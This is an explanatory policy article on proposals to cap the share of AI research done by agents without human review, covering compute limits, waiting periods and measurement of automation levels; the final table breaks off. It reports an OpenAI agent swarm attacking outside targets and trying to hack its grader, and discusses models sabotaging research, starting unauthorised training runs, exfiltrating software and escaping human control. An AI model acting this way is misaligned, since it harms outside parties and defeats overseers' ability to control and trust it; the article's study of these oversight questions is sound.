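# Caps on the share of AI research done autonomously by AI agents

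## What a cap on autonomous AI research would limit

A cap on autonomous AI research limits the research that AI agents can carry out without human review to a fixed percentage of all AI research. AI research means the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems: writing code, preparing data, running experiments, training models and evaluating them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and making choices along the way. Human review is examination by a person who could understand, correct or reject the work. A project that a competent person reviews does not count toward the cap, even if an agent did nearly all the work.

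Developers already rely on AI throughout this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipelines of the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this change came in stages at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote their code and documents themselves. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code on their own and handing hours of work to other agents.

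An experiment from April 2026 gives an idea of how far autonomous AI research can go. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

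AI agents are assisting a researcher if the researcher reads their experiments closely enough to throw out a bad one, even if the researcher does little else. If the agents' findings go straight into the next training run without review, the work is autonomous. Highly automated research is therefore not necessarily autonomous. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development under human supervision, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). If the supervisors review that work closely enough to catch bad experiments, none of the 26% is autonomous for the purposes of a cap.

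### The autonomous share and the cap

Let A be the amount of AI research that agents carry out without human review over some period, and let T be all the AI research in the same period, in the same unit. The autonomous share is

s = A / T

and a cap is the rule

s ≤ c

where c is the highest share that the rule allows. Setting c at 0 forbids unreviewed research altogether, and setting it at 1 allows everything.

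Suppose a company completes 200 research tasks in a month, and agents finish 30 of them without anyone reviewing the work. Its autonomous share is 30/200, or 15%, so a 20% cap would allow ten more of the 200 to go unreviewed. If agents instead finish 50 of the 200 unreviewed, the share is 25%, which breaches the cap. The company can comply by having people review ten of the 50, which lowers the share to 40/200, or 20%. Cancelling those ten tasks would not be enough, because the total would also fall, to 190, and the share would still be 21%.

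The arithmetic has a further consequence that is easy to miss. Write H for all the research that people either do themselves or review, so that T = A + H. The cap then becomes

A ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × H

With c at 20%, the fraction in brackets is one quarter, and the company may leave one task unreviewed for every four that a person has done or examined. If it manages to review ten times as much, it may also leave ten times as much unreviewed. A cap fixes a proportion and leaves the volume of research open. (Tasks are only the easiest unit to picture. Computing power, hours of labour or decisions could take their place, and the same company might then have a quite different share.)

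### Recursive self-improvement

Most proposals to limit automated research are motivated by fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own, more capable successors. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then build a machine superior to itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio regards the concept as speculative and asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to.

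Companies disagree about what counts as AI self-improvement. Fortune reported that some include any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously. Self-improvement in the looser sense has been under way for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Self-improvement in the stricter sense had not happened when Anthropic surveyed its own progress in mid-2026. The company found that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still fell well short of them in choosing which goals to pursue.

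The autonomous share gives a regulator something to measure between these two readings. It rises as people do and review less of the research, and it can be measured before any system is fully autonomous. But it is an imperfect proxy for recursive self-improvement. Agents might do 60% of a company's research unreviewed, all of it routine, while people make every decision about what to build next. Or the unreviewed share might be only 5% but include every step a system needs to produce its successor.

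### Two worries

One reason to limit autonomous research is speed. According to Anthropic, the length of software task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. In March 2024 its Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they once would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with code. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to this, and Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate also covers AI assistance in general, so it does not measure how much of the speed came from work that no person reviewed.

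Speed and review are nonetheless plausibly linked. When an organisation accelerates most of its work, the parts it has not accelerated soon limit its overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic the slow part is now human review of code. A company in that position can go faster by reviewing less, and so can its competitors. Institutions outside the laboratory do not have this option. As Anthropic observes, more intelligence does not reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. If new systems arrive faster than legislatures, regulators and security teams can respond to the last ones, the response may never catch up.

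The other worry is that when agents select the data, write the training code and check one another's results, a company's staff may know that a new model scores higher without knowing what else about it has changed. Today's models occasionally show misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intended. Anthropic thinks such flaws could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of the systems. It thinks capable and well-behaved models could also find solutions that have escaped human researchers, and it does not claim to know which outcome is likelier. A remark from one of its employees suggests how people might begin to lose track of the work. On days when everything breaks, the employee wrote, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is one person's account of bad days, and that person was still nominally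 in charge of the work.

Rapid progress and a lack of human review are separate worries, because either can occur without the other. A cap directly limits unreviewed research, since a person must do or review at least 1 − c of the research. It slows progress only through the time people take to do this, so a company that found a way to review faster could speed up without breaking the rule.

### From the 2024 red line to "Pacing the Frontier"

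The best-known early attempt to set a limit came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed a joint statement at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The first is copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model could not escape it by building a separate successor.

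In terms of the formula, the red line sets c at zero for research that yields a system at least as able as the one doing the work. It is stricter than a cap of zero in two ways. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so having a person review and approve the finished work would not be enough. It also applies to what a system is *able* to do, whereas a cap limits only what agents actually do. The signatories also wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the line. However, they did not define approval, and a year later *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) described the criteria for meaningful human approval as still unclear. A percentage cap has the same problem, because A cannot be counted until someone defines review.

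By 2026, people inside the AI companies were raising the concern themselves. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the signatories' companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

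The signatories asked the United States government to support international work on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or propose a specific number. They said governments should be involved because competition puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure on AI laboratories. Signatories disagreed about how much could happen before governments act. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only internationally and warned that a bad implementation could make matters worse.

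### A graduated limit or a ban

Some people who share these worries want stricter rules than a percentage cap. Representative Ro Khanna plans a federal bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). *Article VIII* of a draft treaty goes further, restricting research that would make frontier models more capable even when humans do it. People who think a small amount of unsupervised work could start a runaway process see a cap of 10% or 20% as permitting that risk. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that handing AI research to AI was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

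One argument for a cap over a ban is that AI already takes part in most AI research. A ban would need a line between ordinary assistance and forbidden self-improvement, and whether a company was breaking the law would depend entirely on that line. A cap needs definitions too, but misclassifying a borderline task would change the measured share by only a fraction of a percentage point, which would put a company in violation only if it was already at the limit. The cap can also be adjusted as people get better at checking what agents do. However, a cap counts all tasks equally, and the few that matter most may fall within the permitted share.

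In practice, people don't always distinguish a cap from a ban. In November 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would grant power to "cap" recursive self-improvement. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI praised them for including a ban on it, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

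Companies now publish measures of how much of their research AI performs, but as of 8 December 2026 no law or published company policy appears to cap the share done autonomously. A California bill introduced on 7 December would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives no percentage for that limit.

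## Which proposals come closest to a cap

No published proposal appears to cap the percentage of AI research that agents do without human review. Several proposals apply a percentage to computing power, regardless of whether people or agents use it. Others, like the 2024 red line, restrict what AI systems may do in research without setting a percentage.

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) closes with a classification of ways to slow AI development. It lists the use of AI to automate AI research as a possible target and a percentage maximum as a possible mechanism. Together these would make something close to a cap on the autonomous share, but the project does not combine them. Its examples of limits on the use of AI in research are requiring weaker models or banning AI from the work altogether. The wider debate was hardly further along in November, when Leicht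 (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what" pacing means.

### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, wrote its plan in the week after the *Pacing the Frontier* statement and describes it as tentative. It wants the United States government to delay the arrival of AI systems above a chosen level of capability. The plan offers four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for work other than capabilities research, a limit on which models may do AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The project would introduce them in roughly that order, starting with the easiest to run. It advises governments to choose between the minimum shares and the limit on models.

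Under the pause, companies would have to stop improving their most advanced models, including those they keep for internal use. One way to enforce this is to make them use 100% of their computing power to run finished models for outside customers (external inference), which would leave none for frontier training. Some progress would continue, because staff could still work out how to run existing models more cheaply, and a company might generate training data to use after the pause. The project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. The pause would stop training runs whether or not humans supervise them.

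Minimum shares of computing power for other uses would let training resume on a small scale. In the project's example, a company must devote at least 70% of its computing power to external inference and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, including training, experiments and the agents that help with them. The project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% spent on capabilities research, so the effective share is closer to 10%. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it used its computing power. The government would also test the company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

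Together the two minimums amount to a cap on capabilities research. Let K be the computing power a company spends on capabilities research and C all the computing power it has. The rule is then

K / C ≤ 1 − 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.05

The rule doesn't depend on who does the research or whether a person reviews it. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power and spends 700 on customers, 250 on published safety research and 50 on capabilities research. It complies even if agents do all of the research and nobody reviews any of it, which makes its autonomous share 100%. Another company with the same computing power, whose staff design and check every experiment, would have an autonomous share of zero but would break the rule if it spent 60 units on capabilities research.

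The two percentages also have different denominators. The 5% is a share of all the company's computing power, most of which goes to serving customers, whereas the autonomous share is a share of research alone. In the example, capabilities research uses 5% of all computing power but 50/300, or about 17%, of the computing power used for research.

The minimums do restrict agents indirectly, because they limit all capabilities research, reviewed or not, to 5% of a company's computing power. But a company that doubled its stock of chips could double that research without breaking the rule, and the same chips would yield more research as agents improved. External inference could also serve as research if an outside firm used a company's model to generate training data and then gave the data back to the company. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated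 data from outside and not to train on their customers' data.

In November two members of the project proposed a direct maximum on the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, classify each as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Companies would then move computing power away from capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts its capabilities share from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. On the AI Futures Project's blog, they estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

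This is the published proposal closest in form to a cap on autonomous research, because it has a numerator, a denominator and a maximum. The numerator deliberately includes any work that makes models more capable, even if the work also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define this category precisely and that it has many edge cases. Like the numerator of the minimum shares, theirs does not depend on how autonomously the work was done, so a training run that people planned and reviewed counts as much as one that an agent launched on its own.

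Their logs would still help a regulator measure autonomy. For each research job, a company would record which agent, if any, started it and which further agents and jobs the job started. A regulator could then identify the work that agents had launched, but would also need a record of whether anyone had examined that work, which the proposed log does not include.

The California bill of 7 December has a similar form, but how close it comes to a cap on autonomy depends on how the law defines recursive self-improvement. If the term means research that AI systems do without people, the bill would cap the autonomous share, measured in computing power. If it covers any use of AI to improve AI, the bill would also restrict supervised work.

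### Limits on which models may do research

As an alternative to the minimum shares, AI Futures Project suggests keeping a company's newest models out of its research. The company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The nine-month figure is a best guess. A regulator could instead bar from research any model above a fixed level of capability.

This rule applies directly to the use of AI in research, but it still does not separate reviewed from unreviewed work. It covers research that AI assists as well as research that AI conducts, so a scientist could not ask a new model for a few lines of code, even if they checked every line. Yet a model ten months old could run the whole research programme unsupervised.

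The project sees other advantages in the delay. A model capable of sabotaging research, or of shaping its successor to share its goals, would have to wait for the chance to do so. The public would probably also get to use new models before their developers put them to work on research, which would give the rest of society some warning. And people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object, since the rule would have little effect if they are right. Enforcing the rule would require auditors to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. The project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would give up the exemptions if companies could exploit them.

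Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to a rule of the same type in two steps. In September, he gave two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the company Hugging Face, without being asked, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

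Amodei proposed that each frontier company first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Because the second step targets "unchecked" progress, it comes close to the concern behind a cap on autonomous research, but the limit he went on to quantify was a delay.

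In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely.

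Amodei bases the speed limit on the observation that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At one extreme, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He says the law should draw a line somewhere in between. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

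Amodei wants to prevent a form of autonomy, but the rule he proposes is a delay. The waiting period depends on how new the model is, whereas a cap on the autonomous share would depend on how much of the research people review. After the 90 days, this rule would let agents do all of a company's research unreviewed. Research would also continue during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a company would carry on with its best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

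A company that improved its models in many small steps might avoid the wait entirely by arguing that no step produced the "significantly greater capabilities" that trigger it. Lifland's estimate of the delay assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the rule for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work can continue during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says the wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days because it is difficult to balance safety against investors' pressure to release models. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.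 The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

Critics disagree about whether the 14-day wait is worth having. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control. Six waits would then add only 84 days, and he suspects that six is an overestimate. He thinks a company in that position should stop whether or not its competitors do. Lifland would also prefer a pause, but considers even 14 days a non-negligible delay and useful practice in running such a rule.

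The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the legal waiting period but wants to change its terms. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes an amendment under which no model could help build its successor until it had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The 90 days would start at release rather than at the end of training, so a company could not satisfy the rule by keeping a model secret for three months. Outsiders would then have time to discover a model's faults before it helped build the next one. This is a kind of human review of the model, but nobody would have to examine the research it later did.

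Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has backed pacing in general terms. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, lists him, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, formerly the chief executive of Google DeepMind, among those who have suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development. Parekh reports that Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. Parekh believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier laboratory to propose a speed limit. If so, Altman had not proposed a comparable one by the end of November.

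*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by members of AI Futures Project, rates a percentage cap on computing power for capabilities research as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Leaving political feasibility aside, it favours using both, because the cap would slow research immediately and the waiting period would bring more of its benefits later. In August, the project had advised choosing only one. Amodei is less keen on limiting computing power. According to Lifland, he sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

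A federal waiting period would not necessarily prevent a state from setting a percentage cap. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. On that view, California could limit the computing power used for self-improvement while federal law regulated how soon companies could use their new models.

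### Limits that depend on the danger

The remaining option in AI Futures Project's plan is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk each company creates, and the government would require the company to stay below a maximum, such as 1% a month. Unreviewed research would count against a company only to the extent that the assessors thought it dangerous. The project considers this the best rule in principle but the hardest to run, because it depends on judgements that companies will try to influence.

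IFP instead proposes that governments prepare now and slow particular kinds of research only if the danger becomes clear. It favors this approach because, in its August 2026 report, it finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research, but much less about how far this will speed up progress or what harm it will do. For example, Anthropic's benchmark results suggested a new and faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in its own tests.

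Under IFP's scheme, experts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work. That work could include spreading existing AI more widely, by serving customers and developing new applications, or research that makes automation safer and society more resilient. IFP expects that even with this pacing, AI could improve much faster than it does today.

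The scheme has no numerical thresholds yet. IFP leaves open which activities it should cover, and asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a United States government body, to develop guidelines for managing the risks. One threshold could be based on the share of research done autonomously. If agents were doing more than, say, 30% of a company's research without review, the company would have to redirect some of its resources. Crossing such a threshold would be lawful and would only trigger a response, unlike exceeding a cap, which is a violation.

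IFP also lists criteria for near-term policies, and a percentage cap would have trouble meeting some of them. IFP says policies should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, but a cap would also count routine tasks. Policies should also avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and a voluntary cap would create that disadvantage if only the cautious adopted it. A cap would more easily meet other criteria, such as bringing benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless, because a company that had to measure its unreviewed work would at least know more about its own research.

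The April 2025 paper *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes four safeguards that developers should have ready before AI agents pass certain thresholds, but it sets no cap of any kind. Twenty participants from universities, industry, civil society and government agreed on the safeguards at a two-day workshop. Two should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering: developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and have tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

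Under the paper's definition, agents automate "most" of a company's software research if losing them would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the company's engineers and researchers. This measures how much the company depends on its agents, which can be very different from the share of research they do autonomously. A company might be far less productive without its agents than without half its staff and still have people review everything the agents produce.

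The other two safeguards are for a threshold that AI agents may never cross, where they could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and only a handful of people helping. By then, developers should be promptly telling their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that AI-accelerated research creates or worsens. They should also have security strong enough to stop thieves, and the AI systems themselves, from taking critical software out of the company. The paper describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so reaching one would not oblige a developer to stop or slow down.

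The requirement to understand training and testing is the safeguard that bears most directly on autonomy. The paper says that people should inspect training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage, and should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. This safeguard specifies which research people have to understand, however small a part of the total it is, whereas a percentage cap would let a company choose which research went unreviewed as long as the total stayed within the limit.

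In the table, a rule counts as affecting autonomy if it depends on what people review or understand, speed if it delays the use of new models, and total effort if it limits the resources that go into research.

| Proposal | Quantity limited | Number | Who would impose it | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: pause | Computing power for anything except external inference | 0% | United States government | Total effort |
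| AI Futures Project: minimum shares | Computing power left for capabilities research | About 5% | United States government | Total effort |
| Dean and Larsen | Computing power for capabilities research | 15% or 20% in their examples | Companies at first, possibly regulators later | Total effort |
| California bill | Computing power for recursive self-improvement | No percentage reported | State of California | Total effort, and perhaps autonomy, depending on the definition |
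| AI Futures Project: older models only | Age of the models that may do or assist AI research | At least 9 months | United States government | Speed |
| Amodei: legal waiting period | Time before a significantly better model may help improve future ones | 60 to 90 days at first | Federal law, with an agency able to extend it | Speed |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | The same, for each model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Anthropic | Speed |
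| Patel | Time a model must be public before it helps build its successor | At least 90 days | Law covering the whole industry | Speed |
| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Existential risk from each company | Under 1% a month in the example | United States government, using independent assessors | All three, as far as they affect risk |
| IFP | Resources for automated research above a risk threshold | Not yet set | United States government, through incentives | Total effort on the riskiest work |
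| *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* | None; developers adopt four safeguards | None | Developers | Autonomy, through human understanding of safety-critical work |

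## Deciding which research counts as autonomous

A regulator who wants to cap the share of AI research done autonomously must first decide how much human involvement keeps a task from counting as autonomous, because people and agents now share much of the work. Depending on that decision, Anthropic's autonomous share in August 2026 was 0%, 26% or more than 90%.

### Six levels of automation

The scale behind those figures comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations that economists use to study automation. Its task descriptions are too broad to show what AI does inside a laboratory, so the three researchers made their own list of more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies, grouped into six categories. They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI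 automates it.

The list includes monitoring training runs, which means watching a run in progress, catching problems and fixing them. The table summarizes Epoch AI's six levels and gives an invented example of this work at each level.

| Level | What AI and people do | Example: monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the charts and fixes faults by hand |
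| AL1: marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but does not change how the work is done or who does it | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2: assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI picks out odd readings; the engineer finds the cause and writes the fix |
| AL3: collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | An agent tests causes that the engineer suggests and drafts two fixes; the engineer chooses one |
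| AL4: leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy; it finds a fault, writes a fix and waits for approval |
| AL5: autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent finds the fault, fixes it and restarts the run, and nobody looks |

Real work can be hard to assign to a level. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally have taken two to three days. The work belongs at level 4 if the engineer checked the fix before using it,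 and close to level 5 if not.

The example also shows why the scale is difficult to use for a cap. Epoch AI designed it to track automation, so it combines how much of the work AI does with how closely a person oversees it. People usually oversee the work less closely when AI does more of it, but a researcher could hand over an entire task and then check every line of the result, or direct an agent closely for a week and never open the finished files.

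### How the cut-off changes the result

Anthropic published its own ratings in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the main results. In August, Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. It led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher.

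Let F(k) be the share of research at level k or above. Anthropic's figures are then

F(5) = 0%, F(4) = 26%, F(3) > 90%

By subtraction, 26% of the research was at level 4, more than 64% was at level 3, and less than 10% was at the three lowest levels. Under a legal cap of 20%, Anthropic would comply easily if only level 5 counted as autonomous, but would breach the cap if level 4 counted too. If level 3 also counted, it would be at more than four times the limit.

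A cut-off at level 3 would treat work under close human direction as autonomous. To comply, Anthropic would have to give up ordinary assistance from agents in most of its research, which is close to a ban. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" even more broadly, to mean any use of AI that accelerates the research. That definition may suit a survey of the field, but a cap based on it could count the work of a scientist who saves ten minutes by asking a chatbot about an error message.

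A cut-off at level 4 gives early warning. Anthropic's share at that cut-off rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while at level 5 there was still nothing to measure. However, at level 4 a person by definition supervises the work and approves the output, so counting all of it would penalise a company for research that its staff had checked thoroughly.

Level 5 is closest to what people ordinarily mean by autonomy, but a company could keep almost any task below it by having someone click "approve" at the end. A cap on unreviewed research therefore needs to count everything at level 5, plus any level 4 work that nobody really examined. Anthropic's published levels do not separate that work from the level 4 work that someone did examine.

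### How far to trust Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic rated its own research, and Epoch AI calls this kind of rating "quite subjective". The border between levels 3 and 4 matters most, because nearly all of Anthropic's research is rated at one of those two levels. If the company reclassified a quarter of the work that Claude leads (level 4) as collaboration (level 3), its level 4 share would fall from 26% to 19.5%, which is under a 20% cap, without any change in how the research was done. A binding cap would give a company a reason to reclassify work this way, which it mostly lacks when reporting voluntarily.

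The zero at level 5 also covers only the work Anthropic measured. Anthropic wrote that Claude was not fully autonomous "for any measured subset of AI R&D work". Even within that work, a category rated at level 4 overall could contain individual tasks that no person looked at.

Independent evidence broadly supports the zero. METR spent August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people and could not yet do major work on the core of model training by itself, although staff saw "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is weaker evidence for the 26%, because it was about how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from retracing most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic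 has promised to admit outside evaluators, who are meant to monitor measures such as these.

Even accurate totals don't show how autonomous work is distributed across projects. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic published only aggregate shares. If Claude leads 26% of the work, it might lead about one task in four in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects and none in the rest. They want companies to report levels of autonomy for each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A flagged line would not necessarily be a closed research loop, since a person might still be supervising it, but inspectors would know to check it.

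The list of tasks also has gaps. It includes decisions such as which experiment to run next, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents, which may matter more for safety. Epoch AI warns that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. A list based on today's jobs would miss such work, so a regulator who counted only listed tasks would leave it out of the numerator.

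Epoch AI suggests that researchers could classify internal AI usage logs by task, which would give a regulator firmer evidence than a company's self-assessment. Companies do not currently publish comparable measures. OpenAI uses the same list of tasks as Anthropic but reports how often its agents succeed at them, which does not reveal the automation level. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making reports like Anthropic's mandatory.

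### Google DeepMind's count of human turns

Google DeepMind uses a different definition. It counts a merge request, which is a proposal to add a finished change to a shared body of code, as fully autonomous if a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in December that, as of September 2026, AI was the main author of 91.3% of the company's code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests were fully autonomous. Huxiu attributes these figures to the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Google published in October.

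The 91.3% measures authorship, as does Anthropic's figure for code written by Claude, which was more than 90% of the code merged as of November, up from more than 80% in May. Neither figure shows whether anyone read the code. Anthropic's authorship figure is easy to confuse with its share of research at level 3 or above, which is also over 90% but covers more than code.

The 11.9% comes closer to measuring autonomy, and a company can calculate it from its logs without asking anyone's opinion. But it is based on how often a person gave instructions, and a person can instruct an agent without reviewing its work. An engineer who writes one careful request and then reads every line of the result produces a "fully autonomous" merge request. Another engineer could tell the agent five times to keep going and merge the code unread, and this would count as human involvement.

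Three short messages, whatever they contain, are enough to take a merge request out of the autonomous group. The definition therefore does not fully support Huxiu's interpretation of the 88.1% outside that group as work in which people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote core modules.

A trend in the number of turns would be ambiguous too. Anthropic found that its staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. The company reads this as evidence of better code, and its other results support this reading, but the rate of these interventions would also fall if people paid less attention.

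Google DeepMind's 11.9% and Anthropic's 0% therefore do not show that Google DeepMind runs more of its research autonomously. A merge request that needed only one or two instructions might well be at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, in which case Anthropic's 26% would be the closer comparison. Even that comparison is rough, because Google DeepMind counted merge requests and Anthropic estimated shares of research work.

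### Hard cases

The table shows how four possible definitions of autonomous work would treat some awkward cases, assuming an agent did nearly all the work in each. A cap on unreviewed research should not apply to the case in the last row.

| Case | Level 4 or above | Level 5 only | Fewer than three human turns | No human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person sets the goal and never looks again | Counts | Counts, if setting a goal is "little" involvement | Counts | Counts |
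| An agent starts other agents, and a person reads only its summary | Counts | Unclear | Depends on whose turns the company counts | Counts, except for work the person examined directly |
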